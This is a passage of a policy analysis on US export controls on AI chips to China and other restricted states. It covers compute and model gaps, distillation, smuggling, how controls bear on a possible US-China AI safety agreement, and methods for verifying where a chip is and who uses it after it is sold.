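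Chinese developers use Huawei's Ascend chips mostly to run finished models. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to Huawei's hardware before releasing it in April 2026, but Inc. Russia reported after Huawei's September conference that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still trained on Nvidia chips. An earlier attempt to use Huawei chips had delayed DeepSeek in training a model, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. If more developers learn to train on Ascends, losing access to rented Nvidia chips will harm them less.

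### Learning from other companies' models

A developer short of chips can save some of the work by distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation can teach a model how to reason through a problem or write working code, but it doesn't replace the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with these companies, and only it can see the full account records. Even an exact count wouldn't show how many months of research the answers saved.

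Those accounts were needed because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not offer their models in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies in other countries with majority owners in places such as China. The American chip rules similarly take a company's parent into account. In June 2026 a cruder restriction cut off foreign nationals from Anthropic's strongest models. On its face, it applied to citizens of allied countries as well as rivals, but it was later reversed and their access restored. Such blocks make distillation harder but can't prevent it while the models have millions of customers elsewhere, any of whom could pass on the answers.

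People in restricted states can download open-weight models without a false account. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted a version of Meta's Llama for intelligence work. Chinese companies now publish many of the strongest open-weight models, including DeepSeek's V4, so American limits on access have no effect on these models.

### Two years behind in chips, months behind in models

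Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power depend on what researchers count. Epoch AI used customs records and domestic production to count all AI chips since 2022, while the UN scientific panel looked only at the 500 largest AI supercomputers. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) reports that a Chinese state research institute puts China ahead of the United States in "intelligent computing capacity".

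| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute acquired since 2022 (Epoch AI, October 2026) | about 10% | 72% |
| 500 largest AI supercomputers (UN scientific panel, July 2026) | 15% | about 75% |
| "Intelligent computing capacity" (Chinese state institute) | 39% | 31% |

The Chinese institute's figure is hard to reconcile with known chip supply, probably because the institute defines AI hardware much more broadly. Western figures may understate China's capacity. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds, because they cover only verified systems and China discloses little. But even if Epoch AI had missed half of China's chips, the United States would still have more than three times as many.

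The lag in models is much shorter. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, according to an Epoch AI estimate that TIME cites. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models from any country were about four months behind the leading closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in July 2026 that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

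A rough calculation shows how the two gaps fit together. The United States has about 7.2 times China's computing power on Epoch AI's figures, and the computing power of AI chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If China's stock grows at that rate too, it will reach the present American level in

ln 7.2 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 2.2 years

Developers also find ways to do more with the same chips. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so the same chip can do about 2.8 times as much after a year. Together, more chips (2.5×) and better methods (2.8×) multiply a country's effective computing power by about seven a year, which is almost exactly the size of the American lead. On these assumptions, China should be about one year behind.

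The measured lag is shorter still, perhaps because a country doesn't train one model on all its chips. Suppose a Chinese developer gathers 100,000 H100-equivalents, around 5 per cent of the country's stock at the end of 2025, and runs them for 90 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed. The training run would use about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, thirty times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so China's shortage of chips wouldn't keep it below most limits an agreement might place on a single run. Developers that are behind can also learn from the leader's products which ideas work, train their models on the answers of the leader's models, and rent chips that aren't counted in China's total.

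The shortage matters more for how many experiments a company can run at once and how many users it can serve. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI, although low prices in China also contribute to the gap. Tests of published models don't measure this difference in scale. They also exclude any stronger model that an American company hasn't released, so the real lag may be longer than the measured one.

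### Russia, Iran and North Korea

No comparable estimate exists for the other three states, but scattered reports suggest they have very little computing power. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had sent Russia 1,111 advanced Dell servers, worth about $300 million, in five months. Each could hold eight AI chips, so the shipment contained at most about 8,900 chips. If Russia put them all in one place, it could do a training run of nearly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, a tenth of the Chinese run above. The Russian bank Sber trains its own GigaChat models. Yandex, Russia's main search company, said in 2025 that it had started one of its models from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen, which saved it much of the initial training.

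Public reports mostly show Iran and North Korea using other countries' models. Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups were the heaviest users of its Gemini model among the state-backed hackers it tracked, and that North Koreans had used it to write job applications. That August, Anthropic reported that North Korean workers with weak programming skills had relied on Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American companies. Both companies shut down accounts, but neither can see what the same people do with an open-weight model on their own machines.

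Running such a model takes few chips. DeepSeek's V4 has up to a trillion parameters, which occupy about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. A single server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, just enough to hold them. With a few smuggled servers, North Korea's hackers could therefore run a private copy of a model only months behind the frontier, while training one would take tens of thousands of chips. Export controls are far better at stopping these states from training such models than from using them.

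### What would have happened without the controls?

Nobody can observe how any of these states would have fared if the United States had sold chips freely. China's technology companies might have bought several times as many chips, or Beijing might have restricted imports anyway to protect Huawei. The effects of individual rules are also hard to separate, because limits on chipmaking equipment hold Huawei back while limits on chip sales give it customers.

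Defenders of the controls point to the gap in computing power. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. Black-market prices support the claim that the controls have some effect. According to Epoch AI, Chinese buyers can pay 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price for smuggled servers, which they would hardly do if they could get enough good chips elsewhere. Defenders attribute the short lag in Chinese models to how well Chinese engineers work under scarcity, and argue that they would have done better with more chips.

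Critics put more weight on the models. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) accepts that controls make computing power harder and more expensive to obtain in the short term, but finds little evidence that the resulting gap will last. It based this partly on Chinese memory makers' plans to ship a newer generation of HBM by 2026. Downing reported in November that none of them makes HBM in volume, which makes that timetable less likely but doesn't rule out success a few years later. Huang and his allies also argue that the controls hand the Chinese market to Huawei, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling*. Huawei's revenue has risen quickly, but the chips in Hong Kong suggest that Beijing would have steered customers towards Huawei even if Washington had let them buy H200s.

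The November rule on remote access may help show which of these readings is right once the deadline for existing rentals passes in February 2027. If rented chips were important for training, and neither smuggled chips nor Huawei's replace them, Chinese models released in late 2027 should be further behind than those released in 2026.

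## Do export controls make an agreement more or less likely?

Export controls could make Beijing more or less willing to sign an agreement, because a government that expects to stay behind has a reason to want limits on the leader, while one that expects to catch up has a reason to refuse them and wait. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports that when news of a possible dialogue broke in May 2026, American specialists disagreed about whether it called for tighter or looser controls. In 2024, the Carnegie Endowment described a "strategy of leverage" that uses American AI exports to extract concessions. Supporters of this strategy include people who want international safety standards and diplomats who want influence in undecided states.

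### Why controls might help

McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, makes the fullest case that controls could lead to an agreement. Writing before the Beijing summit in May, he put China eight months behind the United States in AI. He argues that as long as Beijing thinks it can close that gap, it won't accept limits that would hinder it. If Washington closed every loophole in its controls, the gap could grow to 18 or 24 months. China would then see American AI as a threat to its security and would want an agreement that put even modest limits on it. China would also be more likely to comply, because it would fear that the United States would use its superior models to help detect and punish cheating.

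Bessent made a similar point in May, when he told CNBC he doubted the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were the one so far ahead. Anthropic wants tighter controls for another reason. In a memo summarised by Domino Theory, the company argues that a close race makes developers on both sides release models sooner and test them less, and makes both governments wary of safety rules. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese developers that such controls would hold back.

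McGuire gives no calculation for the 18 to 24 months, but a rough one is possible. The United States has about seven times China's computing power, which corresponds to a lag of roughly one year because a country's effective computing power grows about sevenfold in that time. A lag of 18 months would require an advantage of about 19 times (7^1.5), and a lag of 24 months would require 49 times (7²). If the American stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year and China added no chips, the advantage would reach those levels after about one and two years respectively. China would still be adding Huawei's chips, so the wait would be longer. McGuire also says that models double in capability every four months, so a two-year wait would mean six doublings before serious talks began.

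A longer American lead could also make Washington less willing to sign McGuire's agreement, which would limit American models too. CBS News reported that in September Trump put the American lead at a year or more and told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." A two-year lead is unlikely to make him more willing to make concessions.

Another argument for controls is that Washington can offer to relax them in return for something it wants. In December 2025 Trump announced that American companies could sell the H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, objected that the H200 was nearly six times as powerful as the H20, the best chip that Nvidia could then export to China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the three months to late October 2026,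 and 25 per cent of that would be $600 million. Washington could have asked for incident reports or safety tests instead of a share of revenue.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the controls are losing their value in negotiations. Smuggling weakens them, and better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. Washington has also changed its policy so often that even its allies can't plan around it. The H200 chips that Beijing left in Hong Kong support the argument, because the US has little leverage when it offers chips that China declines.

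The two arguments also conflict, because Washington would have to give up the controls to win a concession, and they preserve a lead only while they stay in place. McGuire would rather keep the lead, and wants the AI dialogue to exclude export controls altogether. Washington could try to do both by selling older chips and keeping the newest. Trump told Fox News in November that China might get Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. But if Beijing expects to get the chips by waiting, it has no reason to offer anything for them.

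Controls might also make an eventual agreement easier to check. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), lists preparations that governments can make before anyone signs: locating the world's AI chips, tracing smuggling routes and keeping advanced chipmaking in a small group of countries. Export controls help with all of these, because officials collect the names of buyers and the destinations of shipments. However, bans also lead to smuggling, and smugglers falsify the records that inspectors would want to start from.

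Spending on enforcement might produce tools that an agreement could reuse. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls depend on abilities that they don't provide: checking who uses a chip after its sale, noticing diversion through third countries and keeping restricted companies from renting the same computing power. An agreement would need much the same ones. Belfield would build his Secure Chips Agreement out of the existing controls, starting with a registry and a unique identity for every advanced chip, then adding records of each change of ownership and random audits, and later security features on the chips themselves.

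But China would have to trust these tools too, and a tracker that reports to the US Commerce Department would look like surveillance to Beijing. Time is also short. Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop meters that count a chip's operations, and another four years to get them into wide enough use. That is a total of five and a half to eight years, and by then a few countries may no longer dominate chipmaking.

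### Why controls might hurt

Chinese officials already suspect that American safety proposals are a form of containment, and they can cite each new control as another example. Before the talks, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that they could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to a column in Jewish World Review. In October 2026 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products and sanctioned Chinese companies over alleged theft of trade secrets. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the order a typical case of overstretching national security. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun made the same complaint about the remote-access rule in November, according to NDTV Profit's *China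 Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*.

Some Americans share the concern. Paul Triolo complained that Anthropic's memo never explains how deeper safety talks would survive "sharper competitive denial". He wrote that publicly attributing Chinese progress to theft and loopholes will make technical dialogue harder. Sebastian Mallaby, a colleague of McGuire's at the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the controls "an act of aggression".

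McGuire replies that China's distrust is older than the chip controls. Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and they think Soviet concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet decline. China also never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, after which Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban within nine months. This history makes it doubtful that lifting the controls would win Beijing's trust, but new controls could still deepen the distrust that already exists.

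The two camps interpret the 2024 Geneva talks in opposite ways. McGuire says the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls on chips. He takes this as proof that Beijing uses safety talks to get technology. But the complaint could equally have been sincere, since a delegation with a real grievance would have said much the same things.

Controls may also make China's chips harder to count by pushing it to make its own. According to a CSIS study cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Chinese companies respond by designing American parts out of their products, which weakens the controls over time. If Huawei replaces Nvidia in Chinese data centres, inspectors will need Beijing's permission even to learn how many chips the country has. McGuire expects China to produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American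 companies in 2026, so the problem is small for now, but it will become more serious if Huawei's output grows. Beijing might also have protected Huawei without the controls.

The most visible drawback of export controls is retaliation. After the United States extended its blacklist in September 2025, China responded with rare-earth controls, and both sides then suspended the new measures. Infostart's *Donald Trump méltatja a kínai alkut, ami szakértők szerint csak tűzszünet* (2025) reports that the wider deal included Chinese purchases of 12 million tonnes of soybeans by January and a ten-percentage-point cut in American tariffs. Several experts expected similar short-lived deals year after year.

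If Beijing can get relief from chip rules by withholding minerals, it doesn't need to offer anything on AI safety, though a defender of controls can point out that this retaliation led to a truce within weeks. Both governments also learned that they could announce a harsh rule and trade its suspension for something else. To weaken China's position, Trump promoted deals with India, Australia and Japan on 17 November 2026 to reduce their dependence on any single supplier of critical minerals, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. But new mines and refineries take years to build. American companies are also exposed through their sales in China. Intel, Broadcom, Qualcomm and Marvell have all earned more revenue there than in the United States, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*.

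Finally, a state that is already being punished has less to lose by refusing. Before November, Washington could threaten to cut off the computing power that Chinese companies rented abroad. Now that the rule does so, Washington can only offer to restore it. If China believed that the relief would come and would last, the offer would be worth as much to it as the threat was, because refusing means going without the same machines. But China has seen Washington reverse its chip policy several times. Russia and North Korea would find such an offer even harder to believe, because the sanctions on them have little to do with AI.

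### Did the rules of 2026 change what China agreed to?

China has made commitments both after Washington loosened its chip controls and after it tightened them, so the timing isn't safe evidence that either concessions or pressure work. Washington loosened the controls in January, and in September China agreed to a regular dialogue and an incident channel. Washington then tightened the controls on 16 November, and three days later, according to Bessent, Xi agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions.

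The January rule probably meant little to Beijing, which turned away most of the chips. The United States also changed its position more than China did before September. McGuire, a critic of Beijing's position, says China had long wanted a dialogue, whereas the Trump administration became willing only after the alarm over Mythos. The September summit also covered many other issues. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) lists lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and Chinese purchases of American coal. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. If so, neither leader was trying to trade chips for safety.

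China could hardly have revised its position on military AI in three days in November. Beijing had also been expecting tougher rules since early that month, when Jensen Huang, the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls on China, resigned as head of Nvidia. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked for consultation. China's readout of the summit did not mention the chip restrictions. The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules* reported that Trump said afterwards he hadn't talked much with Xi about Nvidia.

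Diplomacy also affects when controls are introduced, which makes cause and effect harder to separate. According to Head Topics, US media reported that Trump had put off tougher chip limits. On the day the rule came out, he was asked about divisions in his administration and said, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there." BIS announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale took as a sign of those divisions. Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the AI dialogue, so Beijing is negotiating about safety with the head of a department that helped write the rule.

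The events do count against the strong claim that any new control will make China abandon negotiations. China protested in October and November but kept meeting the Americans. However, talking requires it to give up very little. Nobody asked Beijing to limit a training run in either month, so its behaviour provides almost no evidence about whether controls would make it accept such a limit. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*) that the lack of detail on chips was unsurprising because Beijing was emphasising the broad direction of the relationship.

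### Chips in exchange for safeguards

Mallaby would consider loosening the controls in return for a safety pact. He argues that they didn't stop China from creating powerful AI, so Washington shouldn't treat them as non-negotiable. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement rests on a similar trade. The January 2026 rule already has the form of a conditional offer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the change as a shift from strict exclusion to "managed access". The rule's conditions mostly concern where the chips go and who uses them, but BIS could add some on how buyers test their models.

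An exchange in steps would reduce what each side risks. Suppose that Washington plans ten deliveries of chips, each worth 10 to China, and that after each delivery China must introduce a safeguard that costs it 6. If China takes a delivery and does nothing, it saves 6 but loses the later deliveries, each of which would have left it 4 better off. With *m* deliveries still to come, cheating pays only if

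6 > 4*m*

which means that at most one delivery is left. Until then China does better by complying, and Washington never risks more than one delivery.

A fixed end date would undermine this exchange of chips for safeguards. If ten deliveries were planned, Washington would expect China to cheat on the ninth and tenth and would withhold them. The eighth would then be the last, so the same reasoning would apply to it, and so on back to the first. An open-ended exchange avoids this problem because China always has another generation of chips to lose. Washington would still have to check before each delivery whether China had introduced the previous safeguard.

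Rented computing power would suit such an exchange better than chips, because a cloud company can cut off a customer that breaks the terms, while a delivered chip stays in China. The November rule already requires licences for large rentals to Chinese companies, so Washington could offer the licences in return for verified safeguards. Chatham House suggests restricting adversaries further by controlling who uses a model, what they may ask it and how much. Those controls would also let Washington grant access a little at a time. The drawback for China is that it would be training its models on machines that Washington could have switched off.

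*GPS-Bench* (2026) simulated some of this bargaining with AI agents that played governments and companies based on their public records. When the agents could choose their own partners, they formed 77 coalitions, none of which included players from both the United States and China. When every proposal had to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions did. Those deals included both an exchange of computing power for safety measures and a class of weaker chips that the two sides would verify, but no agent traded the most advanced chips. The agents had no access to governments' private limits, so the results mainly show how far apart the public positions are.

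Others would keep chip controls separate from safety talks. The column in Jewish World Review argues that talks about existential risk need protection from the rest of the economic contest. McGuire also wants to separate the two, but he would tighten the controls at the same time. So far the two governments have instead placed the AI dialogue inside their trade consultations. Separation would leave room for smaller exchanges, in which Washington could share a safety technique without exporting chips. The Carnegie Endowment gives the example of a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, which Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt.

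### Who would have to accept the deal?

Washington would have to believe that it could detect a broken promise before the extra chips had helped China catch up. Beijing would have to believe that the relief from export controls would survive the next trade dispute and the next US president, and that relying on Nvidia again wouldn't expose its companies to a new ban.

Congress is moving away from a deal that would offer Beijing relief from export controls, since the AI Overwatch Act would rule out Blackwell chip sales for at least 18 months. Members of both parties criticised Nvidia's Jensen Huang for lobbying to ease the controls, and the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell demanded to know why the Commerce Department hadn't acted on a classified warning about Megaspeed in May, according to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports*. Yet Congress could also make an American promise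 of relief more credible to Beijing by putting the terms in law, because a later president would need a vote in Congress to repeal them.

Beijing has its own reasons to hesitate over exchanging safeguards for chips. In 2025 it reportedly planned to limit purchases of the H200 and exclude the chip from its subsidy programmes, according to FDD. Its commerce ministry demands that Washington revoke its restrictions and has offered no safeguards in return. Chinese AI companies want the chips more than Huawei or the planners who support it do. But Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the Los Angeles Times that these companies are also far shorter of money than their American rivals, so relief on chips alone would help them less than Washington might assume. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Global Times after the November rule that the United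 States needed to take concrete steps to address the friction it had introduced. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that summits become valuable when they build institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents. An exchange lasting many years would need such institutions.

American chip firms would like to sell more to China. The Semiconductor Industry Association has warned that export controls could harm the American industry without making the United States safer, although a CSIS analysis cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* found no harm to innovation across 30 firms. The industry is less keen on the checks that would come with a conditional sale, and has already objected to location tracking. Nvidia also has little need to compromise while other customers are waiting to buy every chip it doesn't sell to China.

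## How can a chip's location and user be checked after it is sold?

Conditions on a chip sale are hard to enforce if nobody can find the chip a year later. In the recent smuggling cases that Rajaraman and colleagues describe, investigators used shipping and payment records to trace the chips months or years afterwards. Avellar and Grunewald compare ten ways to get this information sooner, all of which they think the United States could introduce within about a year. Six check where a chip is, two check who bought it and two check what the buyer does with it.

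A method's effectiveness is rated high if a state-backed buyer, a company hiding behind a shell firm and a professional smuggler would all find it hard to evade. The ratings are based on the raters' own judgement, not on tests. "Novel" means nobody yet uses the method to enforce export controls.

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
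| Site inspections | Established | High | Invasive |
| Fixed video cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for set-up only |
| Video tours directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return requests | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based location | Novel | High | Not invasive |
| Customer checks before a sale | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
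| Audits of those customer checks | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| Audits of cloud providers | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |

### Papers, visits and cameras

An auditor picks some chips at random and traces each one through invoices, shipping records and warehouse receipts. This can show that Nvidia or a server maker didn't sell directly to a forbidden customer. But many chips pass through distributors and small resellers, and an American company normally isn't liable for what a reseller does unless the company knew about it or ignored warning signs. A foreign reseller is liable under American law, but its files are abroad and it can forge them.

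Site inspectors read the serial numbers on the chips and compare them with those reported to BIS. The Super Micro indictment of 2026 describes an attempt to fool such an inspection. According to Avellar and Grunewald, prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China, so the defendants set up non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the visit.

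Avellar and Grunewald propose that inspectors check the credentials of everyone who meets them, look for tampered labels and make sure the machines run. A stronger but slower test is to switch on a sample of chips and verify each one's identity using a cryptographic key that a replica wouldn't have. Inspectors also need a list to check against. BIS has records of how many chips a company has received in total, but most companies don't have to report how many are currently in the building being inspected.

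Video lets an auditor inspect a data centre without travelling to it. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear material with cameras in tamper-evident housings, and a data centre could install similar cameras, each in view of another. Alternatively, an employee can carry a camera through the building while the auditor directs the route. Both methods get only a medium rating, partly because AI can generate a live feed of a building that appears to comply. An auditor can make faking the feed harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as open a particular rack or hold up a code.

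### Asking for chips back

With random return requests, BIS would draw serial numbers at random from a register of chips and their owners. Each selected owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office, where staff would examine it and send it back. The deadline is short so that an owner can't fetch the chip from another country first. Staff would need secure storage and training to recognise replicas, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

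A small sample is enough to expose a large diversion. If a fraction *f* of the listed chips is missing and BIS requests *n* of them at random, the chance that at least one fails to appear is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of a site's chips are missing and BIS requests 60 at random, the chance that at least one of the 60 is missing is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. The size of the site hardly matters. In the cluster of 36,000 B200s planned for ByteDance in Malaysia, 5 per cent would be 1,800 chips, and BIS would probably discover the loss by requesting 60, or one chip in 600. If 1 per cent were missing, BIS would need to request about 300 chips to have the same chance. If only 36 chips were missing, a sample of 60 would include none of them 94 per cent of the time.

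A missing chip doesn't prove smuggling, because chips also break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. If the register were a year out of date, about a quarter of honest sites would have at least one replaced chip in a sample of 60 (1 − 0.9955⁶⁰ ≈ 0.24). The same study suggests that returns wouldn't be much of a burden. A site with 36,000 chips would already replace about 160 a year, and 60 requests would add just over a third to that.

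The calculation covers only declared chips. At Megaspeed, Nvidia's catalogue was about 50,000 processors short of the reported imports. BIS might have found every chip in a sample drawn from the catalogue, whereas a sample drawn from the import records would almost certainly have included some of the missing ones. Neither list includes chips that a rival state makes itself or that smugglers take before anyone registers them, so no sample, however large, will find them.

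### Timing the chip's answer

Delay-based location needs no visit and no shipping. It relies on a secret key inside each modern AI chip, with which the chip can sign messages, and on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. One check has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. Because the number is new, nobody can have prepared the answer in advance.
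3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature, which identifies the chip.
4. The landmark converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a round trip takes 3 ms, the signal has covered at most 600 km, so the chip is within 300 km of the landmark. It is usually closer, because cables don't run straight and the chip needs time to sign its reply.

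For a data centre in Johor, locating a chip to within 300 km is precise enough to rule out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. A chip in China couldn't reply to a landmark in Johor in under 20 ms. But Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a chip that replies to a landmark in Hanoi in 3 ms could be in either country. Using more landmarks narrows the possible area, because the chip has to be within range of all of them. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) located a B200 to within 79 km in an area with many landmarks, but an older V100 only to within 298 km where the nearest reliable landmark was farther away.

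Companies already use similar timing to check that stored data remains in a particular country, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. Transformer points out that satellite navigation signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake.

A fast answer proves that the chip is near, but a slow one proves very little, because an operator can hold an answer back and a busy network can delay it. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that deliberate delay would itself look suspicious, because the possible locations might then span the whole globe. BIS would then have a reason to investigate, but it still wouldn't know where the chip was.

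Verifying a chip's location costs little. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from IAPS, the American think tank where Grunewald works, estimated that a simple software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald give higher figures of up to $1 million for changes to the chips' built-in software, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 landmark servers at $25,000 each. Even $12.5 million is about half a per cent of what Nvidia earned from licensed sales to China in the three months to late October 2026.

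The main gap in location checks is that they don't work while chips are being shipped, because a chip can't respond until someone has installed it and connected it to a network. According to Transformer, investigations have found that smugglers typically divert chips in transit. A register of chips would partly close this gap, since BIS could investigate any chip that hadn't responded by the date it should have been running.

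An attacker could also try to defeat the check by relaying messages through an approved country, stealing a chip's key or taking over the landmark itself. Relaying adds delay, but the landmark has to tolerate some delay because the timing of legitimate answers varies. Rajaraman and colleagues calculate that each millisecond of tolerance leaves room for about 100 km of extra fibre. They propose building a 5G radio into the chip's package so that messages bypass the operator's software. In their simulations, this system rejected every answer relayed from 300 km away, while ordinary 5G rejected every relayed answer only at 2,000 km. The system would require new chips and a private 5G cell at every approved site.

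Stolen keys are a more basic problem, because a correct signature would no longer show that the right chip had answered. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel suggest identifying each chip by its physical characteristics instead. Their method identified up to 100 per cent of chips correctly, but only in small tests.

### Nvidia's tracking tool

Nvidia already offers a free tool of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in 2025 and which data-centre operators install on their own servers. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the program reads data about the chips and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service. It can also confirm cryptographically that hardware from the Blackwell generation and its successor, Vera Rubin, is genuine. It estimates the chips' location from server data and communication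 delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

Use of the tracking tool was voluntary at first. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that by early November 2026, Nvidia required it for Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that on 30 November, Nvidia said it would also require the tool for some foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI. The tool covers more than 100,000 processors, about as many as would fill three clusters of the size planned for ByteDance.

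Operators run Fleet Intelligence themselves, so they can disable or remove it, as Rajaraman and colleagues note. The delay-based method was meant to avoid this weakness. Nvidia hasn't said when the new requirement takes effect or exactly how audits will establish a chip's location. It hasn't announced penalties either, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

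A seller can count a customer's chips only where the customer gives it access, but it can always stop selling to that customer, as Nvidia did with Megaspeed. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December that the company's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after Nvidia couldn't carry out some inspections. He conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said the company had found no proof against Megaspeed. About a month earlier, Tom's Hardware reports, he had defended his dealings with Megaspeed and said Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips there.

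### Who is using the chip?

Even a perfect location check would not flag ByteDance's lease of chips in Malaysia, because the chips would be at their declared location. Identifying who uses them requires checking the customers.

Exporters already ask buyers for their address, affiliations and accounts. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald would add the names of owners and directors, the intended use and the location of the machines. The exporter would then use automated tools to search company filings for hidden links to blacklisted firms. These checks can stop a bad sale but can't monitor a buyer afterwards, and their reliability depends on the quality of the databases. An independent auditor could confirm that the exporter had done them properly. BIS would also have to compare the exporter's reports with licences and shipments, because an exporter who wants to avoid scrutiny may leave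 a customer out.

An auditor can also compare the declared use with the customer's line of business. A biology laboratory that suddenly uses a huge amount of computing power would be worth investigating. But a front company can have a plausible business, so this check rates low.

The remote-access rule of November 2026 extends customer checks to the data centre's own customers. According to National Law Review, chip sellers now have to keep records of how a foreign data centre screens its tenants, including whether a company from a restricted country owns them. Sellers must also warn the data centre that it needs permission before it starts any restricted rental.

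Audits of cloud providers go further by having each provider calculate every customer's total FLOP from its own logs and bills and report it to BIS or an auditor. A customer can evade this by renting from several providers. For example, ten providers could each rent 750 H100s to the same Chinese company, just under the November rule's limit. Over 90 days, the company could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, but no provider would see more than a tenth of them. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want providers to share information about customers, much as banks do to detect fraud.

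### Hidden access, privacy and lost sales

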